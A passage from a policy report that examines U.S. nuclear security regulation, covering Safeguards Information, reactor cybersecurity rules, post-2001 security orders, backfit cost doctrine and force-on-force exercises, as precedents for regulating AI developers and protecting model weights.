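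Suppose a reactor owner hires an outside engineer to replace the cameras along its fence, and she needs a drawing of the alarm layout. The job gives her the required "need to know", but the owner must also send her fingerprints for an FBI check and determine that she is trustworthy. The owner can then mail her the drawing by first-class post in two sealed envelopes, with "Safeguards Information" marked only on the inner one. She must lock the drawing in a security container whenever she leaves it unattended. She may open a digital copy only on a computer with no connection to any network that unauthorized people can reach. When she has finished, she can destroy the drawing by shredding it into strips no wider than a quarter of an inch.

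Members of Congress, governors and police officers are exempt from the checks because of their positions, but they still need a reason to see the material. Citizens' groups that challenge a plant's license can ask for access too. If a group and the holder of a document disagree about whether the group needs it, the official presiding over the hearing decides.

Research reactors and some other lower-risk licensees follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information—Modified Handling*, which lets them store this information in a locked file cabinet and send it over a network in encrypted files.

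### How it differs from classified information and Restricted Data

Ordinary classified information becomes secret when an authorized official classifies it. The executive order governing this system covers only information that the government owns, controls or has others produce for it, so it normally does not cover a company's privately funded work.

Restricted Data works very differently. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) trace the category to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It now covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Lawyers call such data "born secret". A physicist who worked out a new bomb design alone at home would hold Restricted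 Data as soon as the design existed, even if they had never seen a government document.

| | Safeguards Information | Classified national security information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How licensees protect nuclear plants and materials | Matters whose disclosure could damage national security | Nuclear weapons and the production and use of their materials |
| How it becomes secret | It fits the NRC's list | An official classifies it | Automatically, when someone creates it |
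| Private work | Covered | Normally outside | Covered |
| Who may see it | People with a need to know who pass an FBI check and a background check | People with a clearance and a need to know | People with a clearance and a need to know |

Like Restricted Data, Safeguards Information can cover documents that a private company writes with its own money. But it is much narrower, because it protects the details of a plant's defenses and does not cover reactor science.

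### Penalties and limits

Section 147 also applies to people without a license. Anyone who breaks the rules faces the same civil fines as a reactor owner. A willful violation is a crime that carries up to two years in prison, or up to twenty if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. The NRC can impose extra requirements on any person who "produces, receives, or acquires" the information.

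Congress limited this power. The Commission must apply the "minimum restrictions" needed and explain to Congress why each new regulation or order meets that test. It cannot keep information from the responsible congressional committees, or use the Act to hide the routes and quantities of nuclear waste shipments. People who think the Commission has applied the category too broadly can sue under Freedom of Information Act procedures, and the agency must then justify its secrecy to a judge who considers the question afresh. Under Section 146 of the Act, the Commission can restrict information only when a law gives it that power.

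These limits are worth copying because section 147 can punish people who never agreed to keep a secret. An AI statute that protected "security weaknesses" without similar limits might stop an independent researcher from warning the public about a flaw in a product that millions of people use.

### The proposal to allow networked computers

The June 2026 proposal would loosen the computer rules. A company could keep Safeguards Information on a central server and let authorized people view it from networked computers. Each user's computer would display the information without storing it (a thin client or virtual desktop).

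The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it has historically expected companies to treat this information more like classified material, which it now considers too restrictive. Besides its doubtful argument about non-state attackers, it gives two practical reasons. Cybersecurity has matured since the agency last revised the rules, and isolated computers are a heavy burden for companies designing new reactors. The second reason is strong because the agency also wants designers to build security into new plants from the start, and engineers can't easily do that if they have to work on the drawings at disconnected machines.

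The choice of safeguards is more questionable. The server would have to meet a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard that the Defense Department also applies to contractors that hold its sensitive unclassified information. NIST publishes a tougher supplement for organizations that expect skilled and persistent attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, but the NRC chose the basic standard. The NRC would also leave some precautions for phone calls, such as switching off automatic transcription, to nonbinding guidance.

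### The cybersecurity rule

The design basis threat has included cyberattacks since 2007, and in 2009 the NRC adopted a rule on defending against them. The rule, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* (10 CFR 73.54), requires reactor owners to provide "high assurance" that they have protected the digital systems used for a plant's safety, security and emergency response. It also covers supporting equipment whose failure would harm any of these functions. The rule applies to a cooling pump's controls, the guards' alarm computers and the phone lines to local emergency services, but generally not to a utility's billing system.

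The owner must identify the systems it has to protect and be able to detect an attack on them, limit the damage, fix the weakness and restore the equipment. It must also check that any change to a protected system does not weaken its security. The cybersecurity plan becomes binding in the same way as the owner's other security plans. The owner does not need to submit its detailed procedures, but inspectors can examine them at the plant.

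The NRC's main concern is sabotage. Under 10 CFR 73.54, owners must protect the confidentiality of data only on the systems the rule covers, where stolen data might help an attacker plan a raid. An intruder who copied every customer record on a utility's business network would probably not have breached anything the rule protects.

*Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), the NRC's guide to meeting the rule, recommends dividing a plant's networks into five levels. The internet is at level 0, the company's business networks are at levels 1 and 2, and the most important plant systems are at levels 3 and 4. Data can flow from the plant to the office, so managers can see a pump's temperature at their desks, but commands cannot flow back. Many plants enforce this with a data diode, a device whose hardware can send signals in only one direction, so a hacker who takes over an office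 computer has no network path to the pump.

A worker can still carry malicious software past the diode on a USB drive, so owners must control portable devices as well.

### The rollout and the inspections

Existing plants had until November 23, 2009, to submit their plans. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010) gave them a template. The NRC then let them phase in the work through eight milestones. By the end of 2012 owners had to:

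- set up a team to assess the plant's computers;
- list its critical digital assets, the devices that the rule protects;
- install the one-way barriers between the inner and outer networks;
- restrict portable devices;
- watch for signs of tampering;
- protect the assets that belong to target sets;
- start monitoring those protections.

Most plants finished the eighth milestone, the complete program, by the end of 2017. Starting with the barriers and target sets was sensible because it gave the most dangerous equipment some protection years before the paperwork for everything else was ready.

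NRC inspectors checked the interim measures from 2013 to 2015 and the complete programs from 2017 to 2021. The agency treated most of the violations they found as minor. Outsiders can't easily judge the results because the agency publishes few details, to avoid helping attackers exploit unfixed weaknesses. In a 2019 audit, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the inspections generally gave reasonable assurance of protection. The inspector general also warned that the agency could struggle to keep inspectors with cybersecurity skills and had not yet found good ways to measure how well a plant's defenses performed. Inspectors could more easily confirm that an owner had installed a control than tell whether it would stop a capable hacker.

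Incident reports provide little evidence about cyberattacks on reactors. Since 2015, 10 CFR 73.77 has required owners to notify the NRC of cyberattacks that affect, or could have affected, protected functions. No owner has ever filed a notice under it, but owners have used the general reporting rules for safety and security events instead, so the lack of notices does not prove that no attacks happened. The June 2026 proposal would abolish the separate notices and rely on those general rules.

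The industry has also tried to narrow the program. In June 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to limit 73.54 mainly to devices that could directly cause core damage or sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC (2021) denied the petition seven years later. The 2026 proposal would give owners some of the relief they wanted in a different way, by cutting about 19 percent of the recommended controls in a new version of the guide. Companies applying to build reactors under the older licensing routes could also choose to follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, which bases the program on the harm an attack could cause and requires "reasonable" instead of "high" assurance.

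### Which controls would protect model weights

The Safeguards Information category suits some of an AI developer's documents very well. The developer could share its network maps, test results and unfixed weaknesses with a regulator, and with contractors who need them, without getting a facility clearance. Section 147 would also be a good model for rules that bind cloud companies, since many developers run their models in data centers they don't own.

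The Safeguards Information rules are a poor precedent for protecting the weights themselves. Safeguards Information describes how a plant protects its nuclear material, whereas the weights are the equivalent of the material. A developer also can't keep the weights on an isolated computer in a locked room, because a large model runs on many connected chips and has to serve customers over the internet.

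The thin client fits better because researchers could run experiments on a model through a remote session without downloading it, and most of them would never need direct access to the weights. The NRC's plan to let engineers read a security plan this way is a useful precedent, although weights would need stronger protection than the basic NIST standard provides.

The inventory in 73.54 would also be easy to apply to AI developers. A developer would list every copy of its model weights, along with every system and account that can read them. A company can't guard a copy it has forgotten about, such as one left on a test server.

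The layered network would only partly suit AI developers. A reactor owner needs to keep commands out but can let temperature readings leave. An AI developer has to let customers' questions in and the model's answers out, while keeping the weights inside. A reactor's data diode lets data flow out but not in, so it wouldn't stop the weights from leaving.

Limiting outgoing data would slow the theft of a model's weights. An intruder could copy a hypothetical model with one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second. If the developer capped the servers' total outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, the same theft would take more than eleven days, and the servers could still send customers over 100,000 words a second. The cap would have to apply to the whole system, because an intruder with ten separately capped exits would need only a little over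 a day. The cap also works only if someone is watching for unusual traffic during those eleven days.

Nuclear rules offer no good model for detecting the theft of AI model weights after it happens. Fuel plants measure their stocks of nuclear material, so they can notice a missing kilogram, but copying weights leaves the original in place. An AI regulator would have to rely on records of who read the weights and how much data left the network, and would need to require prompt reports of any suspicious copying. The lack of reports under 73.77 suggests that the regulator should define a reportable event carefully and check whether companies are using the rule.

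The NRC wrote 73.54 and its newer alternative for power reactors, not for the fuel plants where theft is the main concern. Neither is a ready-made rule against digital theft.

### Proposals to make AI research secret

Some proposals go beyond protecting a company's files and would restrict the knowledge itself. Mark and Scher consider a scheme, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, that would let government agencies classify dangerous AI research even when private companies or universities produce it. They argue that algorithmic advances are to AI what nuclear science was to the bomb.

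The history of the atomic bomb offers some support for secrecy. In February 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues began withholding results from publication, including a paper indicating that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Withholding that paper may have set back the German program considerably. Szilard and his colleagues acted voluntarily, before any statute required secrecy, and AI developers already keep many of their methods as trade secrets for commercial reasons.

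However, a country that learned the physics of the bomb still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, and governments could control both. People can do some AI research on personal computers, and much of the field's basic knowledge is already public. Mark and Scher acknowledge that enforcement would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. They also note that prosecutors rarely bring cases over leaked Restricted Data, partly because a trial could reveal more secrets.

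*AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, makes a different argument that relies on existing law. If a chatbot explained how to build a nuclear bomb, its answer might be Restricted Data, even if the model had pieced it together from public sources. The Secretary of Energy or the NRC could subpoena the developer, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the release. If people used the model through a company's website, perhaps only its answers would be secret, because the company can filter them. If a company published the weights of a model that contained recoverable bomb designs, the weights themselves might be "born secret", since nobody could reliably filter every copy.

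This theory covers only nuclear information, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the Act, as would the training methods Mark and Scher have in mind. The theory could also give companies a reason to stop publishing warnings about nuclear misuse. Revealing Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends to harm the United States or has reason to believe the data will be used to do so, and Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's own public warnings could help prove the second condition. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and testing procedures, and they doubt that restrictions on information are the right tool.

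### The First Amendment objections

Both proposals face a First Amendment obstacle, because courts almost never let the government stop a publication in advance. When the Nixon administration tried to keep newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1971. Under the standard Mark and Scher draw from that case, the government must show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and marking a document secret is not enough to show this.

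The main precedent on the government's side is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Howard Morland, a writer, had pieced together the workings of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public sources, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish his article. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication under the Atomic Energy Act. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional, and the Wisconsin ruling binds no other court. The case also shows that an injunction achieves little once several people can work out the same secret.

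For AI, the government would have a weaker case than it had in 1979, when nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that no one had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. A court might accept a ban on publishing tested instructions for a particular weapon, but it would be much less likely to accept a ban on publishing a more efficient way to train models, because the dangers would depend on what someone else later built.

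Constitutional protection for speech differs for algorithms, weights and a model's answers. In the *Bernstein* litigation of the 1990s, a mathematician challenged export rules that required a license to publish his encryption program. The courts treated the program's source code as speech because people could read it and discuss its ideas. Mark and Scher infer that training algorithms are probably protected, while weights are probably not, since they instruct a machine and nobody reads them to learn an idea. They think text that a person produces with a model is probably protected as the person's own speech. The Supreme Court has not settled any of these questions, and other courts have found that software can be both expressive and functional.

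A duty to guard weights against thieves is much easier to defend than a power to classify research, because it doesn't silence anyone. A developer that keeps its weights private has no wish to publish them. Restricting a developer that wants to release its weights to everyone is harder to defend. Mark and Scher think a licensing system could restrict such releases if the law set clear criteria, required prompt decisions, allowed appeals to a court and made the government justify each refusal.

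## Security orders after 11 September 2001 and the question of cost

Many of the security duties reactor owners have today began as NRC orders. Between February 2002 and April 2003 the NRC issued five orders to every operating plant, covering guards, vetting and the kind of attacker owners had to be prepared to defeat. It finished turning them into regulations in 2009.

After the September 11 attacks, the NRC first sent reactor owners a series of threat advisories, and owners tightened their security voluntarily. On February 25, 2002, it made many of these measures binding and added others. In its *Order Modifying Licenses*, the agency explained that the threat had lasted longer than expected and that it wanted the measures inside the regulatory framework. The order went to all 104 commercial reactors (NRC 2002).

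### Five orders in fourteen months

| Subject | Issued | Owners had to comply by | Time to request a hearing | Year of the general rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim security measures | February 25, 2002 | August 31, 2002 | 20 days | 2009 |
| Access authorization | January 7, 2003 | July 7, 2003, for most measures | 20 days | 2009 |
| Design basis threat | April 29, 2003 | October 29, 2004 | 35 days | 2007 |
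| Guard training | April 29, 2003 | October 29, 2004 | 35 days | 2009 |
| Guard working hours | April 29, 2003 | October 29, 2003 | 35 days | 2008 |

All five orders had the same legal basis. The NRC cited sections 103 and 104 of the Atomic Energy Act on licensing, the parts of section 161 that let it set standards and demand records, section 182 on adequate protection, and section 186 on revocation. It also relied on 10 CFR 2.202, the procedure for changing a license by order, which let it put the orders into effect at once, although owners had months to finish the work.

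Each order amended the license and overrode any conflicting regulation. An owner had 20 or 35 days to tell the NRC that it could not comply, that a measure was unnecessary at its plant, or that a measure would make the reactor less safe. In the last case, it had to propose another way to reach the same goal or a schedule for fixing the problem. This was sensible because a barrier that slows attackers can also slow a fire crew.

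The interim measures are secret, but the NRC later described the combined results of the orders in general terms. Owners added patrols, guard posts and barriers, and checked vehicles farther from the plant. The 2002 order also required them to prepare for an aircraft attack and for the loss of large areas of a plant to fire or explosion.

The access order tightened the vetting of workers. Samuel Collins, who ran the NRC's reactor office, signed all five orders. In *Issuance of Order for Compensatory Measures Related to Access Authorization*, Collins (2003) acknowledged that owners had already acted voluntarily but required further steps "as prudent measures".

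The most far-reaching order replaced the attacker that owners had to defend against under 10 CFR 73.1. The NRC's *Issuance of Order Requiring Compliance with Revised Design Basis Threat* (2003) gave owners a year to submit new security plans and six more months to put them fully into effect. The public regulation did not change until 2007, so for four years it described a weaker attacker than the one owners had to defeat.

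The NRC's *Issuance of Order for Compensatory Measures Related to Training Enhancements* (2003) required guards to practice with firearms more often and under more varied conditions, and to run drills that matched their plant's defense. In the same order, the Commission used section 147 of the Act to widen the definition of Safeguards Information so that it could keep the details of the training secret.

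The order on working hours responded to heavy overtime among guards since the attacks, according to the NRC (2003). It was the only one of the five that the agency drafted in public. *Summary of the February 21, 2003, Public Meeting* (Nolan, 2003) records that owners discussed the draft with the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The agency still had to loosen the order after less than three months, in *Relaxation of the Order, Exercising Enforcement Discretion* (NRC, 2003), a July letter to the plant owner Progress Energy.

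The NRC finished approving the revised security plans on October 29, 2004, the same day owners had to have them fully in place. So some owners were probably hiring guards and building barriers before they knew whether the agency would accept their plans.

### What owners and neighbors could contest

An owner, or anyone else an order harmed, could ask for a hearing, but the order stayed in force in the meantime. An owner could also ask the presiding officer to suspend the order's immediate effect, but only by arguing that the NRC had acted on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" instead of adequate evidence. If nobody asked for a hearing, the order became final after 20 or 35 days.

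A hearing could decide only whether the order should stand, so it could help an owner who thought the order went too far but offered little to a neighbor who thought it was too weak. In *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), the D.C. Circuit had let the Commission turn away the attorney general of Massachusetts, who wanted to argue that an order to the Pilgrim plant did not go far enough.

The lawsuit over the 2003 change to the design basis threat ended when the NRC agreed to write a rule, so the court never decided whether the Commission may redefine the attacker by order.

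### From orders to rules

An order binds only the companies it names, so an owner licensed later would have escaped the new duties unless the NRC repeated them in its license. The 2007 rule on the design basis threat closed that gap for the definition of the attacker that plants must defend against. Most of the other duties followed in the 2009 security rule, which took effect that May. Limits on guards' working hours went into the 2008 fitness-for-duty rule, according to an NRC letter reproduced in *NRC Relaxes Fitness-for-Duty Measures at Plants*, from the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

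The public had its first real chance to comment in November 2005, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked which kinds of attack owners should have to resist and how it should treat the twelve factors that Congress had listed. The agency kept the exact details of the attacker secret, on the ground that they could help someone plan an attack. In 2003 it had discussed the new attacker and the training order only with "cleared stakeholders" from industry and government and, on training, with some guards (NRC 2003).

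The NRC extended the comment period for the 2009 rule twice, to five months, held three public meetings and received 48 letters. It consulted the public again in 2008 on the provisions for aircraft attacks and large fires. The NRC moved the aircraft provisions to a different part of its regulations and clarified them, partly because commenters had objected to the original version.

The 2009 rule also went further than the orders, because mock attacks and reviews of the new plans had exposed weaknesses. For example, a plant's two alarm stations now need equivalent equipment, so that no single act within the design basis threat can disable the key functions of both. Owners must also manage conflicts between security and safety.

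But the orders had largely settled the outcome. The NRC first proposed that existing owners resubmit their main security plans, then dropped the idea because it had approved those plans in 2004 and most of the rule resembled the orders. Commenters were discussing measures that were already in place, such as staffed guard posts. A regulator that acts first and consults later can correct mistakes in the details, but it will find it much harder to reconsider the whole approach after companies have paid for it.

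### When the NRC may consider cost

A backfit is a change that the NRC requires at a plant it has already licensed. The agency's first backfit rule, written in 1970, let it require changes that provided "substantial, additional protection" needed for safety or security. Judge Mikva (1987), in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, recounts two opposing criticisms of the rule. The commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident found that the rule had not led the agency to review systematically whether older plants needed improvement. An NRC task force blamed the agency's backfits for billions of dollars in costs to consumers, and thought some had made plants less safe.

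In 1985 the NRC adopted a stricter test, 10 CFR 50.109, which required a backfit to increase protection substantially and by enough to justify its cost. The staff had to analyze nine factors, including how long a plant would be shut down and how much radiation its workers would receive. The rule exempted changes needed to comply with existing requirements or to ensure adequate protection, which the agency also called avoiding "undue risk".

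The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act never allowed the NRC to consider cost when it ordered a backfit. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument but threw out the rule anyway. In Mikva's reading, the Act has two tiers:

- **Adequate protection.** Under section 182, the Commission must decide what adequate protection requires and impose it on every owner, without considering cost at either stage.
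- **Anything beyond it.** Under section 161, the Commission may demand more, and may weigh the cost when it decides whether to do so.

The NRC had told the court that it would not excuse an owner from the adequate protection standard because of cost, but it planned to weigh cost whenever it raised the standard. The court rejected the rule because this would have let cost influence the minimum level of protection.

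The court argued from the text that Congress knew how to require cost-benefit analysis, as it had in a 1936 flood control law, but wrote section 182 purely in terms of health and safety. The legislative record supported this reading. In 1974 an industry representative urged Congress to make the agency show that new safety requirements were worth their cost, and a congressman replied that this would probably mean changing the Act. The court also cited the Supreme Court's 1961 *Power Reactor* decision, in which the side defending the construction permit had conceded that the Commission could not consider what the company had already spent on the plant. Mikva admitted that the 1961 holding was narrower than his own.

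Judge Williams agreed that the rule had to go back to the agency and that the agency could consider cost above the minimum. He declined to join the long discussion of section 182 because the two sides did not disagree about it.

The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988. According to NRC guidance, it now bars the agency from considering cost in decisions about "ensuring, defining, or redefining" adequate protection. ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989) reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld this version the next year. Cost can still influence the choice between two measures that would each provide adequate protection.

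Suppose the NRC finds that every plant needs a new $10 million vehicle barrier to be adequately protected. Every owner must build it, even one that is losing money and might close the plant instead. If plants are already adequately protected and the NRC wants better cameras, also at $10 million a plant, it has to show that the cameras would bring a substantial gain worth that price. The two measures cost the same, so the outcome depends on whether the NRC considers them necessary for adequate protection.

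### How the security orders avoided the cost test

The Commission justified the security orders as necessary for adequate protection of the public, so it did not have to weigh their cost. But in the 2002 order it also wrote that owners' responses to its advisories had already been "adequate to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection". An owner could have argued that anything more was an improvement and had to pass the cost test. The Commission's reason for requiring more was that the high threat had persisted, and that is a reasonable ground for deciding that voluntary measures were no longer enough. Still, the order shows how easily an agency can move a measure from one category to the other.

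Cost may also have influenced the design basis threat indirectly. The Commission called its 2003 version the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to defeat under existing law. In a letter on the draft rule, POGO (2006) argued that the agency should instead base the threat on what terrorists could actually do. It pointed to a Department of Energy film about the weapons terrorists use and claimed that NRC commissioners had lobbied the department to classify it.

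POGO had identified a weakness in the doctrine. What a private guard force can handle depends partly on legal limits on its weapons and partly on how many guards the company pays for. The Commission denied that it had considered what owners could afford, and the Ninth Circuit accepted its approach in 2009. The rule against considering cost is therefore better at preventing an open cost-benefit calculation than at keeping cost out of a judgment about what is reasonable to expect of a company.

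Once the staff had settled the minimum, they could be more candid about burdens. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission let owners leave shift handovers out of guards' average working hours, explaining that tracking this time was not worth the burden and that the order would protect the public without it.

### Who pays

The Nuclear Energy Institute has estimated that the industry spent more than $2 billion on additional security in about the first decade after the attacks, or roughly $30 million for each of about 65 plant sites. This is the industry's own figure, and outsiders cannot check it item by item because the security plans are secret. Guards' wages also recur every year, unlike the cost of building a wall.

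Who pays for security depends on where the plant is. In states that regulate electricity prices, a utility can usually recover reasonable security costs from its customers. Days after the attacks, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale electricity prices, said it would also approve recovery of prudent security spending. A plant that sells into a competitive market gets the market price regardless of what it spends on security, so its shareholders bear more of the cost.

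Reactor owners also pay for most of the NRC itself. Since 1990 Congress has required the agency to recover most or all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Owners pay an annual fee for each operating reactor, around $5 million in recent years, and hourly charges for inspections and license reviews. Taxpayers cover some of the agency's general homeland security work.

AI developers have no regulated customers who would automatically cover their security costs. The largest developers could easily afford fees on this scale, but a flat annual fee would be a much greater burden for a small company. An AI regulator would therefore do better to base its fees on a developer's size or computing power.

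### Using orders for a technology that changes within months

Suppose an AI regulator learns that hackers can read model weights through a flaw in software that every large developer uses. An ordinary rule might take years. With an order, the regulator could require each developer to install a fix within two weeks, or to explain within three days why it cannot, and could keep the flaw secret until all of them have finished. The NRC's orders were slower, but they still reached every plant years before the corresponding rules.

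An AI regulator could issue similar orders only if developers already held licenses, because the NRC's orders worked by changing licenses. Without licenses, the regulator could only send nonbinding advisories, as the NRC did for the first five and a half months after the attacks.

Orders for AI should also expire. The NRC's "interim" measures of 2002 lasted until the agency replaced them, and the main rule took seven years to finish. An AI order that old might regulate software that nobody uses. An eighteen-month limit, renewable once if the regulator publishes its reasons and proposes a rule, would force the regulator to make each requirement permanent or drop it.

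Secret orders need outside scrutiny before companies spend money complying with them. The NRC could show drafts to industry experts with clearances, while citizen groups mostly had to wait for the rules. An AI regulator could give clearances to a few independent specialists, have them review each draft, and publish a summary of their objections. The working hours order suggests that the regulator should draft orders in public whenever the details would not help an attacker.

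The hearing procedure would need two changes. A judge outside the agency should be able to review the decision to put an order into effect immediately, and do so within days, since two weeks offline could ruin a small developer. The law should also let outsiders argue that an order is too weak, which the NRC's procedure did not allow.

The cost doctrine is worth copying in part. Without a minimum level of security set regardless of cost, the company with the weakest finances could always argue for weaker security. But the NRC had decades of engineering experience behind its judgment of what was adequate, and an AI regulator would start with very little experience. The AI regulator should have to state in each order whether a measure is part of that minimum or an improvement that must justify its cost, and give reasons that a court can review.

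## Force-on-force exercises: testing whether the security works

The orders and rules that followed September 11 added guards, barriers and alarms at every plant. The NRC tests whether these defenses would stop an attack by running force-on-force exercises, in which a team of mock attackers tries to reach a reactor's vital equipment while the plant's own guards try to stop them.

### How an exercise runs

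Until the end of 2025, NRC inspectors ran force-on-force exercises at each plant every three years, in two phases, according to the NRC's annual *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

In the first phase, inspectors walk around the site to see how many defenders it has and where they would take up positions. They then play out attacks on a model of the plant and discuss what the police and other outside agencies would do. Active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command help them write attack scenarios that probe the weak points the inspectors have found.

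In the second phase, the mock attackers carry out a scenario on the real site, trying to reach a complete target set and simulate destroying it. Both sides carry weapons that fire lasers, and controllers follow the action and rule on simulated explosions. The plant needs two guard forces that day, one to take part and one to protect the reactor, so the owner knows the date in advance and the attackers lose the advantage of surprise.

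The NRC sorted the outcomes into four categories. In the invented plant with two cooling pumps, they would look like this:

- **Effective:** the guards stop the attackers before they reach either pump.
- **Marginal:** the attackers "destroy" one pump, but the guards stop them before they reach the second.
- **Ineffective:** the attackers "destroy" both pumps.
- **Indeterminate:** something artificial spoils the test, such as a controller's serious mistake.

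If an exercise exposes a serious weakness, the owner must cover it promptly, for example with an extra guard post, while working on a permanent fix. An ineffective exercise also counted as an inspection finding. The NRC grades findings from green, for very low significance, through white and yellow to red, and it graded every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 green. A plant whose guards failed to protect the reactor in a mock attack therefore got the same grade as a plant with a minor lapse. The NRC defends these grades on the grounds that weaknesses get fixed quickly and that simulations and time-outs can distort results, but a green grade leads to no further regulatory action once the owner has corrected the problem.

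### The 1990s program and its cancellation

The NRC began staging mock attacks in 1991 under a program called the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation (OSRE), at first testing each plant about once every eight years. By 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and guards at 27 of those 57 failed to stop the attackers from simulating a meltdown, according to Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*.

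That is a failure rate of 47 percent, but the count comes from a longtime critic of the industry. It can't be checked against the NRC's annual reports to Congress, because Congress did not require them until 2005. If the count is right, security was worse than the rate suggests, because owners had strengthened it before the tests and the attacker they had to defeat was weaker than the one the NRC adopted in 2003.

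The industry pressed the NRC to end the program, and the agency did so in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the OSRE team, filed a formal dissent that August, and several colleagues endorsed it. Senior managers refused to reverse the decision. The dissenters then leaked their concerns to the press, and the NRC brought the program back while it reviewed how to replace it.

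Reactor owners and the Nuclear Energy Institute wanted each plant to run its own exercises instead, while the NRC watched. Orrik dissented again and called this a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman writes that the NRC was about to adopt the industry's plan anyway when the September 11 attacks made it politically impossible.

### Section 170D

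The NRC restarted the exercises in November 2004 on a three-year cycle. Its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which it had set up after the attacks, oversaw them. In 2005 Congress wrote the program into law, largely through the efforts of Edward Markey, then a congressman from Massachusetts. The new section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act appears in the U.S. Code's *Security evaluations*. It requires the following:

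- At least once every three years, the Commission "shall conduct security evaluations" of the ability of a plant's private guards to defend against the design basis threat.
- The evaluations must include force-on-force exercises that simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable".
- The Commission must mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results, as it "determines to be necessary and appropriate".
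- The Commission must report the results of each evaluation to Congress every year, in classified and unclassified versions.

Congress also let the Commission decide which classes of facility to evaluate. In 2014 the commissioners voted unanimously to stop running exercises at plants being dismantled, according to Dillon's *NRC Excludes Force-On-Force Security Inspections at Decom Sites* (2014).

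### The contractor on both sides

The conflict of interest clause addressed a dispute then about a year old. When the exercises resumed in 2004, the Nuclear Energy Institute hired Wackenhut, a security contractor, to supply and manage the mock attackers. Wackenhut also employed the guards at nearly half of the country's nuclear plants, so its attackers would often face its own guards. If the attackers won, the company would look bad to a customer.

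The watchdog group POGO and some members of Congress objected. They could point to a January 2004 report by the Energy Department's inspector general that Wackenhut guards at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee had seen the attack plans before a test the previous summer. The NRC let Wackenhut keep the job, arguing that the agency itself controlled the scenarios and judged the attackers' performance.

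In section 170D, Congress told the Commission to deal with conflicts of interest as it saw fit, rather than banning such arrangements. That left the decision with the agency that had already accepted this arrangement.

### Results since the restart

Plants have done much better in the exercises since 2004. In 2012 the NRC inspected 22 power plants and one fuel plant, and in one exercise the attackers simulated damaging or destroying a complete target set, according to the Congressional Research Service. Eleven of the 23 inspections found some deficiency, usually one the NRC considered minor.

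In 2025 the NRC held 33 exercises at 18 sites, one of them a fuel plant. It rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. It canceled another three because of bad weather or the government shutdown. From 2018 to 2025 it recorded eight ineffective exercises, with none in 2020 or 2024 and never more than two in a year.

Lyman puts the recent failure rate at five to ten percent of plants a year. The 2025 results are close to that range. The two failures that year were about 6 percent of the exercises, or 11 percent of the sites if each happened at a different site. The rate was zero in 2020 and 2024.

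The fall from 47 percent is probably a real improvement, because owners have hired more guards and now train for a test they know is coming. Some of it may reflect changes in the tests, since the current exercises use different attackers and scoring from those in the 1990s.

### Sleeping guards and routine enforcement

Mock attacks can't show how alert the guards are on an ordinary night. In 1987 the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant, because operators were sleeping on duty. Twenty years later, guards there were sleeping in the "ready room", where armed responders wait for an alarm. In March 2007 a former security manager at Wackenhut, the guards' employer, wrote to the NRC about it. The agency passed the complaint to the plant's owner, Exelon, which found no evidence that guards were sleeping.

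Kerry Beal, one of the guards, then filmed his colleagues asleep, and the New York television station WCBS broadcast the video that September. Exelon replaced Wackenhut with its own guards. In January 2009 the NRC proposed fining Exelon $65,000, a small sum for the country's largest owner of reactors.

A worker with a camera caught the guards, whom the NRC's inspectors and the company's own investigation both missed. The NRC's worst mistake was asking the company to investigate itself, which bears on who should run the exercises.

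Most enforcement is more routine. In 2025 the NRC carried out 162 security inspections and recorded 64 findings, of which 41 concerned cybersecurity and 62 were in its lowest categories. Findings fell 48 percent from 2024, while inspections fell only 10 percent, from 180. The NRC attributes the drop in findings largely to fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and partly to a new style of inspection. In June 2025 it told inspectors to complete only the minimum number of checks that each procedure requires. Inspectors who check less will usually find less, so the drop is weak evidence that security improved.

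### The April 2026 decision

The NRC had already begun to reduce its role in the exercises. In 2018 the commissioners kept NRC-run exercises but asked for a lighter program. In May 2024 they approved a reduction from two NRC-run exercises per plant every three years to one, along with closer inspection of an exercise that the company runs. The change took effect on January 1, 2026.

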